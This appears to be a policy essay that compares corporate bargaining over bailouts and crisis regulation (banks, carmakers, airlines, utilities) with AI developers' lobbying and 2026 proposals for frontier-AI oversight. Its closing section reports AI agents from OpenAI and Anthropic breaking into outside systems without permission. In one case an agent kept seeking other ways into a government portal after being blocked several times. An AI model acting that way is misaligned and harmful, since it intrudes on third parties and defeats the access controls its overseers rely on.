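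More recent research supports this. *Politics and Finance* (Akey, Gupta and Lewellen, 2025) reviews evidence that firms with political ties obtain contracts, cheaper debt and lighter enforcement as well as bailouts. Benjamin Blau and colleagues found, in an often-repeated result, that financial firms received roughly $500 of TARP support for each dollar they had spent on lobbying in the previous five years. Big banks both lobby more and need larger rescues, so the ratio should not be read as a rate of return on lobbying.

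Woll is skeptical that lobbying decides much. She cites a study of nearly a hundred randomly chosen issues in American politics that found almost no link between money spent and policy change. The two bodies of research can both be right, because they concern different decisions. A change in the law needs many votes and attracts opponents, while a rescue can depend on a few officials acting quickly. Connections don't guarantee a rescue, though. Enron's large donations and a call from a former Treasury Secretary did not save it.

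### The cases side by side

| Case | Harm feared from refusing | Firm's alternative | When the state set conditions | Could officials check the firm's claims? | What the state obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler, 1979 | High: jobs | Bankruptcy | Before the guarantees | Yes, with access to every document | Shared sacrifices, warrants |
| Airlines, 2001 grants | High | Weak for most | Security law came later | Partly; losses capped each grant | Service duty |
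| Airlines, 2001 guarantees | Low | Good for Delta and American | Before each guarantee | Yes, business plans | Fees and warrants; many refusals |
| Terrorism insurers, 2002 | Medium: stalled building | Good: exclude terrorism | In the same law | Little | Duty to offer cover, recoupment |
| Enron, 2001 | Low | None | No deal | Partly, by asking others | No deal |
| Nine large banks, 2008 | Very high | Good for the strongest | Mostly at once; tighter pay limits later | Little | 5 percent dividend, small warrants |
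| AIG, 2008 | Very high | None | Shares agreed after first money | Little | 79.9 percent, a new chief executive |
| GM and Chrysler, 2009 | High, but bankruptcy could limit it | None | In stages | Yes, business plans | Shares, wiped-out owners |
| PG&E, 2001 | High, until the state bought the power | Good: bankruptcy | In a 2003 settlement | Yes | Continued state regulation |
| Texas energy companies, 2021 | High: household bills | Good for sellers | In a separate law | Partly | Winterization, no refunds |
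| Airlines, 2020 | Very high | Weak for most | With the money | Little time | Job protection, small warrants |
| California utilities, 2019 | High | Weak | In the same law | Yes, existing inspections | Cash and safety duties |
| Nuclear companies, 1957 | None yet; the state wanted reactors | Good: coal plants | In the same law | Little; no accident record | Purchase of insurance |
| Three Mile Island's owner, after 1979 | High: a radioactive site | None | During the clean-up | Yes | A third of the cost |
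| BP, 2010 | High: an open well | Weak: needed permits | No public money | Not at first | $20 billion fund |
| Spirit, 2026 | Low | Liquidation | Before any money | Yes, in bankruptcy | No deal |

The model accounts for most of the extreme cases, including AIG and the nuclear companies. The airlines of 2020 had few alternatives but still got cheap help because officials feared mass layoffs. Spirit is the hardest case to fit because it had almost no alternative, yet no deal followed. The model doesn't explain this outcome because it leaves out creditors and disagreements among officials.

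Woll warns against "tautological statements that infer power from outcome". That is a risk here because officials' fears are easiest to judge from what they went on to do, and a firm's alternatives look clearer in hindsight. The safest comparisons are between firms in the same crisis whose alternatives were visible at the time, such as Delta and America West in 2002, or HSBC and Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008. In both pairs, the state took no stake in the firm that could find money elsewhere.

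## Do the rules made in a crisis last?

The state can lose what it obtains in a crisis once the crisis has passed. Congress gave the airlines' ban on share buybacks an end date, but it meant most of the rules it wrote for banks after 2008 to be permanent. The law professor John Coffee of Columbia argues that the industry weakens such rules as public attention fades, while Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that many were mistakes to begin with and are too hard to remove. Both accept that Congress passes its biggest financial laws after crashes.

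### Coffee's curve and Romano's ratchet

*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) builds on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organize better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Banks are a small group, while investors and taxpayers are a large one. Coffee argues that a crash makes the public angry enough for politicians to mobilize it, and reform passes. The public then loses interest while the banks stay engaged. Regulators write the new rules hesitantly and enforce them weakly, and eventually Congress trims the law itself. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

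The best example in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) is a part of the Dodd-Frank Act that never took effect. In 2010, Congress told regulators to stop banks from paying bonuses that encourage dangerous risks. The regulators' 2011 draft would have let each big bank's board largely decide which of its traders the limits covered. Banks resisted even this draft, and regulators issued a new one in 2016, which the Trump administration shelved.

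Coffee's oldest example, the South Sea Bubble of 1720, is weaker. He says an angry Parliament responded to it by banning companies without a royal charter. But Parliament passed the ban in June, before the South Sea Company's shares collapsed, and the company supported it to keep out competitors. This fits Stigler's account of regulation better than Coffee's.

Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that lawmakers have to act before anyone understands what caused a crisis, so they adopt proposals already drafted for other problems. She cites the main audit rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as an example. Undoing a mistake then takes both houses of Congress and the president, and it took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one costly audit requirement. Dodd-Frank ordered 400 new rules, and agencies had missed 104 deadlines by its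 first anniversary. Romano proposes a sunset clause, an expiry date that forces Congress to reconsider the law in calmer times.

Her best evidence comes from *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2024), which counts the restrictive words in federal banking regulations between 1915 and 2016 and links their growth to major banking laws. The count grew by an average of 17 percent in the year after a law that followed a crisis, compared with 3 percent after other laws. Deregulation shortened the rulebook in the late 1990s, but within a few years it was longer than ever.

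That comparison rests on six crisis laws and eleven others. The count also grew at very different rates from crisis to crisis. It rose by 12 percent a year around the Great Depression and 11 percent around the 2008 crisis, but only 2 percent around the savings and loan failures of the 1980s, which cost the government more than the 2008 crisis did. Her evidence is good on whether crises produce rules but much weaker on whether the rules stay strict, because her texts end two years before Congress made its main cuts to Dodd-Frank and because, as she acknowledges, counting words can miss lax enforcement.

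### Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank put every bank with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, including regular stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked a Senate committee to raise that threshold. His bank, which mostly served technology start-ups, was approaching $50 billion, and he described its business as low-risk. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties, and the Federal Reserve then loosened its rules for many of the banks between the old and new thresholds.

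Coffee agreed that $50 billion had probably been too low. But he warned that year that banks between the two thresholds needed more supervision, because Countrywide, the mortgage lender that nearly collapsed in 2008, had been that size. Silicon Valley Bank was also in that range as its assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

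More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000. That weekend the government guaranteed all of them, using an exception reserved for failures that threaten the financial system. Congress had raised the threshold on the theory that banks of this size posed no such threat. The shareholders lost everything. Federal deposit insurers later charged other banks about $16 billion to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors there and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend.

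Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, led a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The review's *Executive Summary* lists the bank's managers first among the causes, followed by supervisors who were slow to see problems and make the bank fix them, and the loosening that followed the 2018 law. Under the older rules, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it had to hold in December 2022, and 17 percent short two months later. But the older stress tests might have missed the danger, since the Fed's scenarios at the time assumed low interest rates. The review concluded that stricter rules might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient (quoted in regreport.info, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

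The Fed's inspector general later wrote a separate report. In *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, interprets it as finding that the looser rules were not to blame, except while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Barr wanted stricter rules and the firm's clients generally wanted looser ones, so neither reading is neutral. But even the law firm's exception covers years when the bank was growing fast and could have changed course more easily.

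The review also helps to settle part of the argument between Coffee and Romano. It found that the loosening both reduced standards and increased complexity. The Fed had replaced one threshold with several categories of bank, each with its own requirements. That can look like more regulation by Romano's method but is plainly less by Coffee's, so the two professors may be measuring different things.

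What happened afterward fits Coffee's view better than Romano's. In July 2023 regulators proposed raising capital requirements for banks with more than $100 billion by about 16 percent overall. The banks campaigned against the plan, and the regulators never adopted it. Congress also passed no major banking law in response to the failure, which counts against Romano's view, although the panic was short and no depositor lost money. In November 2025 regulators loosened a limit on the largest banks' leverage, effective April 2026, and the Fed planned to cut its supervision staff by about 30 percent by the end of 2026.

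### Money market funds: a ban on rescues that lasted twelve years

Money market funds promise to return every dollar investors put in. One large fund broke that promise in September 2008 because it held Lehman Brothers' debt. Investors rushed to withdraw their money from similar funds until the Treasury guaranteed those funds. A few weeks later, Congress barred the Treasury from using the same source of money for such a guarantee again.

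That ban made reform more urgent, because the funds could still suffer a run. ThinkAdvisor's *Fight to Reform Money Market Funds Continues* (2012) quotes a warning that they were "operating without a net". Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, wanted the funds either to let their share prices move with the value of their investments, or to hold a reserve against losses and delay part of each large withdrawal. Her *Statement of SEC Chairman Mary L. Schapiro on Money Market Fund Reform* (August 2012) announced that three of the five commissioners would not support the plan. Two of them replied that the evidence did not justify her changes (Hamilton, 2012, *Commissioners Paredes and Gallagher Issue Joint Statement on Money Fund Reform*). The Systemic Risk Council (2012), a private group led by a former head of the deposit insurer, urged other regulators to act before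 the next run.

The commission adopted a compromise in 2014. Some funds for large investors had to let their prices move, and a fund could suspend withdrawals if its liquid assets fell below 30 percent of the total. About a trillion dollars then moved into safer funds that hold government debt, which was a success. But the withdrawal rule backfired in March 2020. The economists Lei Li, Yi Li, Marco Macchiavelli and Xing Zhou found that investors left fastest from funds close to the 30 percent line, because they wanted to get out before the fund could stop them.

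Congress had banned Treasury guarantees to make a refusal to rescue the funds credible. In the next crisis it lifted the ban until the end of the year, and the Federal Reserve lent banks money to buy the funds' assets. In 2023 the commission abolished the suspension rule and raised the minimum for liquid assets to 50 percent.

Both professors could cite this case as support. The industry stopped the stronger plan once the panic was over, as Coffee would predict. The 2014 rule was a mistake that took nine years to correct, as Romano would predict, though regulators wrote it six years after the panic and had plenty of time to think.

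### What became of the carmakers' agreement

The 2009 agreement set a target of 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. Two years later, thirteen carmakers agreed to aim for 54.5 by 2025, according to the White House's *President Obama Announces Historic 54.5 mpg Fuel Efficiency Standard* (2011). They agreed on the condition that regulators review the later targets halfway through. Two days after Donald Trump's election in 2016, their trade group asked his team to revise those targets because gasoline was cheap and few people were buying electric cars, according to Reuters' *Here’s What the Auto Industry Wants From Donald Trump* (2016).

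The standards then changed with each president. Trump's agencies relaxed them in 2020, Biden's raised them in 2022 and again in 2024, and Trump's lowered them in 2026. Carmakers did not always want changes this large. In 2019, seventeen of them asked Trump for a compromise with California. When he went ahead anyway, Ford and Honda made their own deal with the state, while GM, Toyota and Chrysler's new parent company joined the administration's side in court. Two of the companies that taxpayers had rescued were fighting California's emission rules again ten years after promising to stop. GM changed sides again after Biden won.

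Two separate laws govern the same cars, and the rules under one have lasted better than those under the other. The Environmental Protection Agency based its greenhouse-gas limits on its finding that these gases endanger the public. In February 2026 it withdrew the finding, which ended every limit, including those for 2012 to 2016 that came out of the 2009 agreement (EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). Fuel-economy standards rest on a 1975 act of Congress, passed after an oil crisis, so the Trump administration could weaken them but not abolish them. At 892 pages, its final rule of September 2026 is another example of a longer rule that demands less. It aims for an average of 34.9 miles per gallon by 2031, down from 50.4 under Biden, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). That is slightly below the 2009 target for 2016, although the two figures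 are not fully comparable because the older one gave credit for better air conditioning.

The surviving standard also carries no penalty. A carmaker used to pay a fine per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which its fleet missed the target. At the $14 rate that regulators introduced in 2016, a company that missed by 2 miles per gallon would have owed $280 per car. The industry and the first Trump administration delayed that rate for years, and courts twice ruled against the delay. In July 2025 Congress set the fine at zero and left the rest of the law in place (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties*).

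In June, manufacturers asked a court not to restore the greenhouse-gas limits. Guillén (2026), in *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*, reports that they warned compliance would force them to restrict sales of gasoline cars. The carmakers' trade group said regulators "made the right call" in September. States are still challenging the repeal, and a later president could tighten the fuel-economy rules again.

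Coffee's curve fits this history only loosely, because the rules followed elections more closely than they followed public attention. He allows for this in a 2018 comparison, explaining that Europe had kept more of its post-2008 bank rules because no single election there can give one party control of the whole system. The European Commission has since postponed some rules on banks' trading risks to avoid putting European banks at a disadvantage.

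### What survived

| Rule or body | Origin | Who bears the cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal deposit insurance | Bank runs, 1933 | Banks, through premiums | In force |
| Separation of commercial and investment banking | Same law, 1933 | Banks, through lost business | Repealed in 1999 |
| Fuel-economy standards | Oil crisis, 1970s | Carmakers and car buyers | Weakened; no fines |
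| INPO, the nuclear inspection body | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Reactor owners | In force |
| Federal airport screeners | September 11 attacks, 2001 | Passengers and taxpayers | In force |
| Audit oversight board | Enron and WorldCom, 2002 | Companies that sell shares, and brokers | In force |
| Strict supervision from $50 billion | Financial crisis, 2010 | Banks | Threshold now $250 billion |
| Limits on bankers' bonuses | Financial crisis, 2010 | Banks | Never adopted |
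| Greenhouse-gas limits on cars | Agreement of 2009 | Carmakers and car buyers | Repealed; in court |

The organizations in this list have lasted better than the rules. The Banking Act of 1933 offers the clearest comparison because it both created the federal deposit insurer and separated commercial banking from investment banking. The Federal Reserve loosened that separation in the 1980s and Congress repealed it in 1999, while the insurer now covers deposits up to a much higher limit than it did originally.

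Whether a rule lasts depends less on who pays for it than on what the payer gets in return. Banks pay for deposit insurance, which keeps their customers calm. Reactor owners pay for INPO because another company's accident could cost them money and permits. Airlines were glad to hand the checkpoints over to the government. A higher capital requirement or a mileage target costs the firm money and mostly benefits other people, so the firm keeps lobbying against it. California's wildfire fund has lasted so far because the utilities' credit ratings depend on it.

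Putting a rule into statute helps it last, as the two sets of car standards show, but only modestly. Congress wrote both the bonus limits and the $50 billion threshold into law, yet regulators never carried out the limits, and Congress raised the threshold after eight years.

A permanent regulator is not always strict either. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 and let it draw its budget from the Federal Reserve so that hostile lawmakers could not cut its funding in the yearly spending bills. Trump's appointees at the bureau cut back its work, and in July 2025 Congress nearly halved the amount it could draw. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress set up in 1989 after the savings and loan failures, relied on fees from the lenders it supervised. Lenders could choose their regulator, so the office had a reason to be lenient. Countrywide switched to it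 in 2007, and Dodd-Frank later abolished the office.

Romano's sunset clauses would make it easier for an industry to get rid of a rule it dislikes. If a rule expires unless Congress renews it, the industry needs only one chamber to do nothing, at a time when the public has stopped watching. But when the industry wants the renewal, an expiry date gives Congress leverage. Congress put expiry dates on the insurers' terrorism backstop and the nuclear liability cap, and used several of the renewals to move more of the risk back to the companies.

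A compulsory review, without automatic expiry of the rules, is a milder alternative, and the carmakers' 2011 agreement included one. Obama's Environmental Protection Agency finished its review more than a year early, in the last days of his presidency, and kept the targets. Trump's appointees reopened the review and in 2018 decided the targets should not stand.

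## What have AI developers opposed, and what have they asked for, so far?

Banks and carmakers had argued with regulators for decades before 2008, so their resistance is easy to document. The AI developers' record covers only a few years and includes no government rescue. It is also less consistent, because some developers campaigned against safety rules in 2024 and 2025 and then asked for binding ones in 2026.

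### The California bill that divided them

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. The bill aimed to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, and would have let the state's attorney general sue developers that broke its rules.

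OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that regulating the risks it addressed was a job for the federal government. Anthropic objected to an early version, mainly because it would have let the state punish a developer before any harm occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, also supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

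OpenAI's case for leaving AI regulation to the federal government would have been more persuasive if the company had kept asking for strong federal rules. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that a federal agency license the most capable models. But in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

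### One national rule, or none

In early 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI policy. Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis. They would tell officials about their models' risks and abilities in return for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable ones. He gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although Newsom had already vetoed it. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and warned that such laws would help China catch up.

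Under that bargain, a company would have escaped binding state rules without accepting binding federal ones. The carmakers also wanted one national standard in place of California's, but in 2009 they got a binding one. Google also asked the federal government to preempt state rules on frontier models. Anthropic answered the same invitation by asking the government to test models for national-security risks and to tighten export controls on chips.

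In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei argued in The New York Times that this would leave the country with neither state rules nor a national policy. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

The companies also disagreed about milder rules. That September, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's successor to the vetoed bill, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had accepted federal or European safety commitments as complying with the state's rules. In July, Meta had refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general AI models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

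Some of these disputes moved into election campaigns. A political fund called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who prefer a light national framework to state laws. Its largest donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Meta set up its own political funds and committed tens of millions of dollars. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules.

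### Tax credits, loans and a withdrawn "backstop"

OpenAI was also asking for financial help. In his March 2025 letter Lehane endorsed tax credits, loans and government guarantees to bring enough capital into AI infrastructure. In May OpenAI (2025) asked the Energy Department for "capital and credit enhancement", meaning public support that makes private borrowing cheaper.

The most detailed request came on October 27, when Lehane (2025) asked the White House and Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. The credit is worth 35 percent of the investment, so the owner of a data center with $10 billion of qualifying costs would save $3.5 billion in tax. OpenAI rents much of its computing power, so it would have gained partly through lower prices. Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment and raw materials,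 and faster environmental permits for new power plants and data centers.

On November 5 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in a Wall Street Journal interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance data-center chips. The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she replied, "Exactly." She withdrew the word within hours, saying it had "muddied the point". The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. He said the only loan guarantees it had discussed were for chip factories in the United States.

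Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* pairs Friar's remark with one by Altman, from a podcast released the same day, that "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort". The two remarks concern different risks. Altman explained that he meant a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that used AI to disrupt critical infrastructure, and that he did not want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. His explanation is credible, because the podcast's host had been asking about nuclear-style insurance. But a developer whose model had enabled such an attack would benefit if the state paid the victims, even without an insurance policy.

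David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier model developers, and that if one failed, others would replace it. Officials had reasoned the same way about Enron. That reasoning is sound if one developer fails, but less so if investors abandon all of them at once. Sacks also made his promise in a calm year, when such promises are easy to make and so rarely persuade anyone.

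Senator Elizabeth Warren was among those not persuaded. In a November 18 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she asked Sacks whether anyone in the administration had prepared an "explicit or implicit backstop" for an AI company. She suspected OpenAI of tying itself to the wider economy so that the government would have to rescue it. Sacks had not replied by late January.

She then wrote to Altman in a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) released on January 28, noting that he had declined guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but had not rejected public loans and guarantees for the industry. OpenAI would gain a great deal from industry-wide help, because it had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years and ended 2025 with annualized revenue of $20 billion.

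Warren estimated a gap of up to $300 billion. OpenAI had forecast sales of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030. Warren generously counted $200 billion for each of the five years from 2029 to 2033. That gives

100 + 5 × 200 = $1,100 billion,

or $300 billion less than the commitments. The sum leaves out OpenAI's sales before 2028 and new money from investors, which would narrow the gap, and all its other costs, which would widen it. It is good evidence that OpenAI depended on continued fundraising, but weak evidence that it planned on a rescue.

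She also overstates one request in her letters. In November she wrote that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees or grants under a wartime production law, and that this money could prop up its data centers. Lehane had asked for that money for manufacturers and suppliers of raw materials. The tax credit was the request that covered data centers directly.

In all of this, OpenAI was asking the state for help building something the government wanted, much as the nuclear companies did in the 1950s, rather than for a rescue.

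### Five percent for the public

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares in the summer of 2026, and Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same proportion. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values OpenAI's contribution at about $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. No other developer had said it would take part.

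The idea predated the recent pressure on OpenAI. The company proposed a public wealth fund in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), and Fortune (2026) cites a report that Altman first raised a government stake with President Trump in early 2025. But the talks became public days after OpenAI had delayed a model at the government's request, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

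In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half of the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax payable in shares, as Fortune (2026) reported. His fund would have voting power that the government could use to block harmful decisions. Settling for 5 percent would cost the companies much less.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that investors thought the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favor. The talks were at a very early stage, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Government ownership could also harm oversight, because the government would lose money when it held back one of OpenAI's models. It would also lose money if the company failed, which would give officials another reason to rescue it.

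A rescuer normally demands shares because the firm has no other source of money. OpenAI was offering shares before it needed help, in a year when private investors still valued it at hundreds of billions of dollars.

### From three plans to a call for slower progress

By mid-July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that regulation was urgent because AI systems had gone in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions had not sped up.

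*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares the three plans. All three men wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single American-led body to set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei went furthest and asked for a federal agency, modeled on the aviation regulator, that could block a release.

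On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the access of employees, that democratic governments and the industry together govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman agreed with the plan within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported its direction.

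The government was less keen on regulation. Trump called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Many Democrats wanted to act. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, told ABC News, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The history of banking and airport security partly supports his view.

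### Four steps and no penalty

On September 29 Trump signed an accord at the White House with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to four steps:

1. They set up internal controls on the risks of their frontier models.
2. They monitor internally whether those controls work.
3. They hire an independent outside auditor to check them.
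4. A committee of each company's board reviews the reports of the internal and external auditors.

The accord is voluntary and contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The signers left open the possibility of writing the steps into law "over time". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

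The four steps resemble the financial controls that American companies follow, but they lack the audit oversight board and the prison terms that Congress added after Enron. A company can therefore hire a lenient auditor without penalty.

Trump expected AI companies to enforce the voluntary accord themselves, saying "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Nuclear operators do police one another, but they share the cost of accidents and a regulator backs up their policing. The accord doesn't make AI companies share one another's losses, and a rival's scandal may bring them customers.

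### A leaked bill and two November essays

In October the news site Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required evaluators to have a license, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

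The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's June plan for an agency that could block releases. Anthropic may have written it to pass a Republican Congress. Even so, a draft statute is better evidence of what a company would settle for than an essay is.

On November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the leading developers called for limits again. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law:

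- Developers assess the risks of their models.
- Independent parties test the models and audit the companies.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- Speed limits keep AI systems from improving themselves without human control.
- The law paces the most advanced development as a whole.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases, a stronger power than the leaked draft gave it. But he rejected a full halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

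Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A developer would have to prove its safeguards before it crossed the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. By then, eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed no new law.

### Alarm, share listings or capture?

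The simplest explanation is that the companies mean what they say, and their own decisions give this some support. Amodei said Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and postponed by six weeks the first and longest stage of training its next model. OpenAI halted the rollout of a model the day before the accord and paused training of its most advanced models. Such delays cost money in a race with rivals, but the companies chose them and could end them at any time.

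It is easier to believe that Anthropic is sincere, because it supported California's amended bill in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, when the White House and most of the industry were taking the opposite position. OpenAI's change is more recent and may reflect new evidence, since AI systems advanced quickly in 2026 and some of the company's own agents broke into outside websites. It may also reflect politics, because by September voters were worried about AI and an election was weeks away.

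A second explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI were about to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes the suspicion that looking cautious may attract investors and that talk of future dangers draws attention away from data centers, surveillance and the military use of AI. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for years, and the record supports this. The planned share sales explain the campaign's timing better than they explain its demands, because a law that let officials stop a company's next product would normally lower its share price.

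Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse. But he argues that a company that leads the race and is preparing to sell shares should not decide how fast everyone goes, even if its chief executive is sincere. Amodei's proposal to put the limits in law partly meets this objection, but the voluntary accord does not meet it at all.

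Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, arguing that audits and evaluators are fixed costs. If they cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 40 percent of the revenue of a startup that earns $50 million. This is Stigler's point about incumbents who use rules to keep out rivals, and it would be a strong objection to a law that covered every developer.

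The July plans, however, covered only the few most powerful models. With a high threshold, startups would pay nothing, and the wait between models would slow the leaders while smaller companies caught up. A wait that applied equally to every company would do more to protect the leaders' position. Sacks's charge therefore depends on where lawmakers set the threshold, which they have not yet done. Safety advocates worry about setting it too high, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

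Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring a policy that harms the public, and there is no federal law to judge yet. The clearest candidates so far are the veto of SB 1047, which followed heavy lobbying, and an accord without penalties. In both cases, industry influence would have led to fewer duties for developers, the opposite of what Sacks describes.

### Which developers were hostile to oversight?

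| Developer | Opposed | Supported or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 1047; state rules on frontier models | Public credit and tax breaks in 2025; a public stake, independent testing and binding limits in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Early version of SB 1047; ten-year ban on state laws | Amended SB 1047; SB 53; federal power over releases; a draft bill overriding some state laws |
| Google | SB 1047; state rules on frontier models | European code; independent testing in 2026 |
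| Meta | SB 1047; European code | September accord |
| xAI | Most of the European code | SB 1047; the direction of Amodei's September plan |

The label "hostile to oversight" fits Meta best. It fits OpenAI and Google fairly well in 2024 and 2025, at least on state law, but much less well in 2026. It fits Anthropic poorly, although the leaked bill is a reason to read the legislation it proposes as closely as its essays. Musk's company doesn't fit any pattern.

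OpenAI comes closest to the industries in the earlier cases, because it opposed state safety rules and sought public money in the same letter. In March 2025 it asked for relief from state law while offering only voluntary cooperation with the federal government, which had no binding safety rules for frontier models. Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on state laws because Congress had nothing to replace them with. Whether a developer thinks state rules should end before federal ones exist is a better test of its attitude than whether it says it wants regulation.

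## What would AI developers probably ask for after a serious incident?

The closest thing to a test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic entered computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The breaches did little damage, so they are better evidence of how developers behave after an embarrassment than after a disaster.

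### Apologies, pauses and free credits

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had hacked other organizations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that in June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had got into non-public parts of a government health-statistics portal. *OpenAI Agents Hacked Australian Government Site, and Officials Weren't Notified For Months* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the agent looked for other ways in after the portal blocked it several times. The agent reached no patient records.

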